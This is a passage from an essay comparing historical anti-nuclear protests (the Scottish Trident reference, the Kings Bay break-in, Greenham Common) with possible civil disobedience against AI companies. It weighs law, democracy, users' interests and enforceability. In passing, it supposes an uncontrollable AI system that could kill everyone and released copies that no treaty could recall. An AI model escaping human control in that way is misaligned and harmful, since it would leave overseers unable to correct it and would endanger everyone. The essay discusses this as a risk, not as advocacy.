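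Scottish prosecutors can't appeal against a jury's acquittal, but they can ask senior judges to settle the law for future cases. In March 2001 the High Court answered such a request, holding that Britain's deployment of Trident in peacetime didn't break customary international law. According to the summary in LCCSA's *Lord Advocate's Reference No.1 of 2000* (2001), the court reasoned that the rules against threatening to use such weapons applied only in wartime, and that deploying them wasn't a threat in the legal sense because Britain wasn't aiming at a specific target.

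The women stayed free, but nobody could safely rely on their argument again. AI protesters would have an even weaker version of it, because the women could cite international law on weapons, whereas no law forbids a company to try to build superintelligence. And if missiles without a specific target don't count as a threat, a court is unlikely to count AI research as one, even if that research might endanger everybody.

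American courts have been stricter. On the night of 4 April 2018, the fiftieth anniversary of Martin Luther King's murder, seven Catholic activists broke into Kings Bay, a Trident submarine base in Georgia. They poured their own blood on a naval emblem, painted messages, hammered on a replica warhead and willingly submitted to arrest about two hours later, according to NPR's *Longtime Anti-Nuclear Activists Face Prison, Again, After Breaking Into Naval Base* (2020) and The Nation's *Religious Beliefs Are Struck Down as Defense for Nuclear Protest* (2019).

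The trial judge barred the seven protesters from citing their religious motives or arguing necessity, Democracy Now! (2019) reported, and a jury convicted them all of three felonies and a misdemeanour. The oldest, 80-year-old Elizabeth McAlister, had already served 17 months when the court sentenced her. The priest Stephen Kelly received 33 months. In 2021 an appeals court upheld three of the convictions and ruled that the law protecting religious freedom doesn't excuse destructive conduct that compromises national security (Conley, 2021, *11th Circ. Affirms Convictions For Sub Base Nuke Protesters*).

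A Scottish judge ordered acquittals for damaging real equipment, while an American judge wouldn't let a jury hear the defendants' reasons for damaging a replica. These outcomes depended on what each judge allowed the defendants to argue, so they are very weak evidence of which act was better justified. The Kings Bay activists' act is easier to justify in that they put hardly anyone but themselves at risk. But they did nothing to the submarines, so their protest has to be justified as communication.

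### States and companies

Elected governments decided to keep Britain's nuclear weapons, and in 1983 voters rejected a party that opposed them. Protesters who tried to force the government to give up the weapons had to explain why they should override that choice. People who obstruct an AI company override only its executives' decisions, which is easier to defend.

But the same difference gives AI protesters a lawful alternative that Russell lacked. No authority could order the United States and the Soviet Union to disarm, which is why he wanted a world government. A legislature can order a company to stop, at least in its own country. Until legislators have refused to do so, it is harder for protesters to claim that blocking the company's door is a last resort.

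### Demonstrated and predicted harm

In 1961 people knew that a nuclear bomb could destroy a city, because the United States had destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. They disagreed about whether governments would use the weapons again. People now disagree about both whether an AI system could kill everyone and whether it would. This weakens the case for disobedience, since protesters are burdening others over a danger that nobody has seen.

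The lack of a demonstration like Hiroshima may also make AI more dangerous. Leaders were careful with nuclear weapons partly because they had seen photographs of Hiroshima, and the Cuban missile crisis frightened them into more care. If an uncontrollable AI came without such a warning, people would have to become careful without having been frightened first. That is a good reason to draw attention to the danger early.

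### Users

Ordinary people did not use cruise missiles, though they may have believed the missiles protected them. Hundreds of millions of people use AI to write, study or get advice, and some hope that better systems will cure their illnesses. These users have more to lose if protesters succeed, so the protesters owe them a better explanation. Protesters could reduce this difficulty by asking companies to stop building more powerful systems but keep the existing ones running. Users would then give up only possible improvements, such as those cures.

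### Counting missiles and copying software

The INF Treaty worked for three decades partly because each side could check what the other was doing, as Soviet inspectors did at Greenham in 1988. Missiles are large and can't be copied, whereas someone can copy an AI system and send it abroad in an afternoon. A ban on AI would therefore be harder to enforce, and protests calling for one are less likely to succeed. The difference is smaller for systems that companies haven't built yet, because training the most powerful ones takes enormous numbers of specialised chips, which inspectors could count.

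Delay is also more dangerous with AI because AI systems can be copied. The Greenham women failed to keep the missiles out in 1983, but governments could still remove them a few years later. If someone releases a dangerous AI system, no treaty can reliably bring back every copy. AI protesters therefore have a stronger reason than the Greenham women did to act before the system they fear exists, although the evidence that it would be dangerous is weakest then.
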